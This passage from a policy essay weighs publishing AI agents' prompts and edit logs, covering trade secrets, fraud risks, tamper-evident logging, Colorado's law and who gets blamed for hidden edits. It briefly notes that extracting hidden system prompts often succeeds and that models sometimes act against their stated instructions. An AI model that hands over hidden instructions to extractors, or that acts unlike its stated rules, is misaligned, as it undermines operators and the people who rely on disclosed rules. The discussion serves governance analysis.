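Companies object that prompts contain trade secrets. This is fair from a company whose main product is a carefully written prompt, and policymakers have made allowances for it. Colorado does not require developers to disclose trade secrets, according to the law firm Finnegan, and ExecutiveGov reports that under the White House memo, agencies are not to demand model weights or other sensitive technical data. But the objection is weak for a refund rule, since the shop has to tell customers if it expects them to bring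 proof, and weaker still for the date of an edit.

Disclosure could also help attackers. If a prompt tells the agent not to ask for photos on claims under $20, fraudsters who read it could file claims for $19. In the survey by Neumann and colleagues, 73% of participants accepted security risks as a valid argument against publishing prompts, yet 89% wanted some transparency. The shop could remove such lines before publishing, but it could also remove rules it is ashamed of. Secrecy may not protect the shop much. According to the studies that Neumann and colleagues reviewed, people who try to extract hidden prompts often succeed, so a determined fraudster may already have the text while honest customers do not. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that attackers could also steal identifiers or use them to pick out particular agents and their users.

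Few people will read the logs. In the survey, only 27% of choices about what to disclose were for complete prompts, and 23% were for summaries. A shop that makes five changes a day would add more than 1,800 entries a year. But the customer needs only the few entries that affected her claim, and one interested reader can find a problem on everyone else's behalf, as Simon Willison did when he discovered the gap in xAI's published prompts.

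That gap is also the best argument that publishing prompts reveals too little, because the harmful lines had come from code outside the published files. Even a complete prompt may be a poor guide to behaviour. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh reviewed 287 papers and found contradictory claims about whether models reliably follow such instructions. They warn of a "compliance illusion", in which a firm satisfies a regulator with well-chosen words while its system does something else. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) also notes that models do not always act on the values stated in their prompts.

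Neumann, Sargeant and Singh would therefore combine prompts with tests of behaviour that cover every layer of instructions. An edit log can also include tools, memory, code and the model, as the shop's does. But the shop can't record changes that its supplier doesn't tell it about. Colorado's law addresses this by requiring developers to tell the businesses that use their systems about material changes.

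Dishonest operators can falsify their records, and this problem is harder to solve. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes tamper-evident records and a named human owner for every agent. An operator can make a log tamper-evident by adding to each entry a short code computed from the entry before it. If the manager later rewrites the entry for May 12, the code in the next entry no longer matches. She could recompute all the later codes too, so the shop would have to regularly send the newest code to an outsider. Chan, Kolt and colleagues suggest digital signatures to stop people from forging IDs, but note that the reader must still trust whoever created the ID.

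None of this stops the manager from entering a false reason or giving an order by phone. An edit that reaches the model is harder to hide because the text passes through the software. Agents can record their activity automatically, as *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out, and a supplier that runs the model may keep a copy of its inputs. If the shop's log omits the clerk's message but the supplier's copy contains it, a court will want to know why. This check fails if the operator runs everything on its own machines or if the supplier has promised business customers not to keep logs.

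Firms might also use disclosure to shift responsibility to users. A shop could argue that it had published its agent's instructions and that the customer should have read them before buying. Staufer and colleagues found that companies selling agent platforms generally leave it to their business customers to tell people they are dealing with an AI. Those businesses could then try to pass the burden on to the public. The Air Canada decision suggests a good reply, since the tribunal did not expect customers to check one part of a company's website against another. Lawmakers could apply the same principle by making firms responsible for the effects of a rule even if they had published it.

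### The public, the affected person and the court

Several of these objections apply much more strongly to publishing every record than to disclosing records selectively. Chan, Ezell and colleagues suggest giving each party the minimum information it needs. Some parties might receive only statistics or records without names, while an investigator with a good reason could request specific records that identify people.

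Public disclosure helps people who don't yet suspect anything. It also lets outsiders compare versions and notice a bad edit, as users did with Grok. But attackers can read public files, and a public log with names could expose the clerk to abuse over a policy she did not write. The shop could publish the current rules and the dates of changes, without names.

The affected person needs less information, but it has to concern her own case. The kettle customer should learn which rule the agent applied, when the shop introduced it and whether anyone intervened in her claim. She doesn't need the clerk's name or other customers' records. The shop should send this without waiting for a request, because she has no reason to ask about an edit she has never heard of. Such a notice would cover only one case, so a rejected job applicant could not tell from it whether a rule about career gaps had hurt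 women more than men.

A regulator or court can look for that kind of pattern if it gets the full log, with names, old prompts and memory files, and it can protect trade secrets during the review. But somebody usually has to complain first, and the operator must have kept the records. Chan, Ezell and colleagues also warn that governments could abuse detailed records of agents' activity to watch the people who use them, which is a good reason to make investigators justify each request.

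Colorado's law uses all three routes. Businesses can post a prominent public notice to meet the duty to announce that they use an automated system. A person who receives an unfavourable decision gets the description of the system's role and, PPC Land reports, can also learn the system's name, version and developer. The attorney general can use the three-year records to investigate, but nobody else can enforce the act. A firm generally gets 60 days to fix a curable violation.

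The records could matter most in discrimination cases, which people can still bring under Colorado's other laws. Davis Polk explains that the developer and the business using the system each pay according to their fault, and that contracts shifting this liability are void. If the retailer's recruitment chief wrote the rule about career gaps, an edit log would help the vendor show that the retailer should pay.

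For most hidden edits, telling the affected person would probably do the most good. She is the one with a reason to object, and she can't ask a regulator or court for the log if she doesn't know that anyone changed the agent.

### What disclosure does to trust and blame

Greater trust in AI was among the most common reasons people gave for wanting transparency in the survey by Neumann and colleagues. One participant wrote, "To me this is all about who is assigning the prompts." But participants were asked what they wanted, and their reactions to learning about a real edit were not tested. One participant who read examples of prompts complained of "hidden instructions that feels deceptive".

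Disclosure may reduce trust, sometimes rightly. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, people who read the chatbot's manipulative instructions were harder to persuade, and they had good reason to be more careful. A shop whose manager secretly ordered refusals would also deserve to lose trust.

The evidence on blame is indirect. If customers judge as Carro and Lagnado's participants did, they would shift blame from the agent to the manager on learning of an explicit order. A vague notice, such as "our team recently updated the assistant's guidance", might barely affect whom they blame.

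If that is right, operators have a reason to be selective about what they disclose. A shop would gladly disclose that a manager stepped in to approve a generous refund, but would rather let the agent take the blame for a manager's harsh refusal. As long as disclosure is voluntary, a customer who isn't told of any human involvement can't conclude that there was none.
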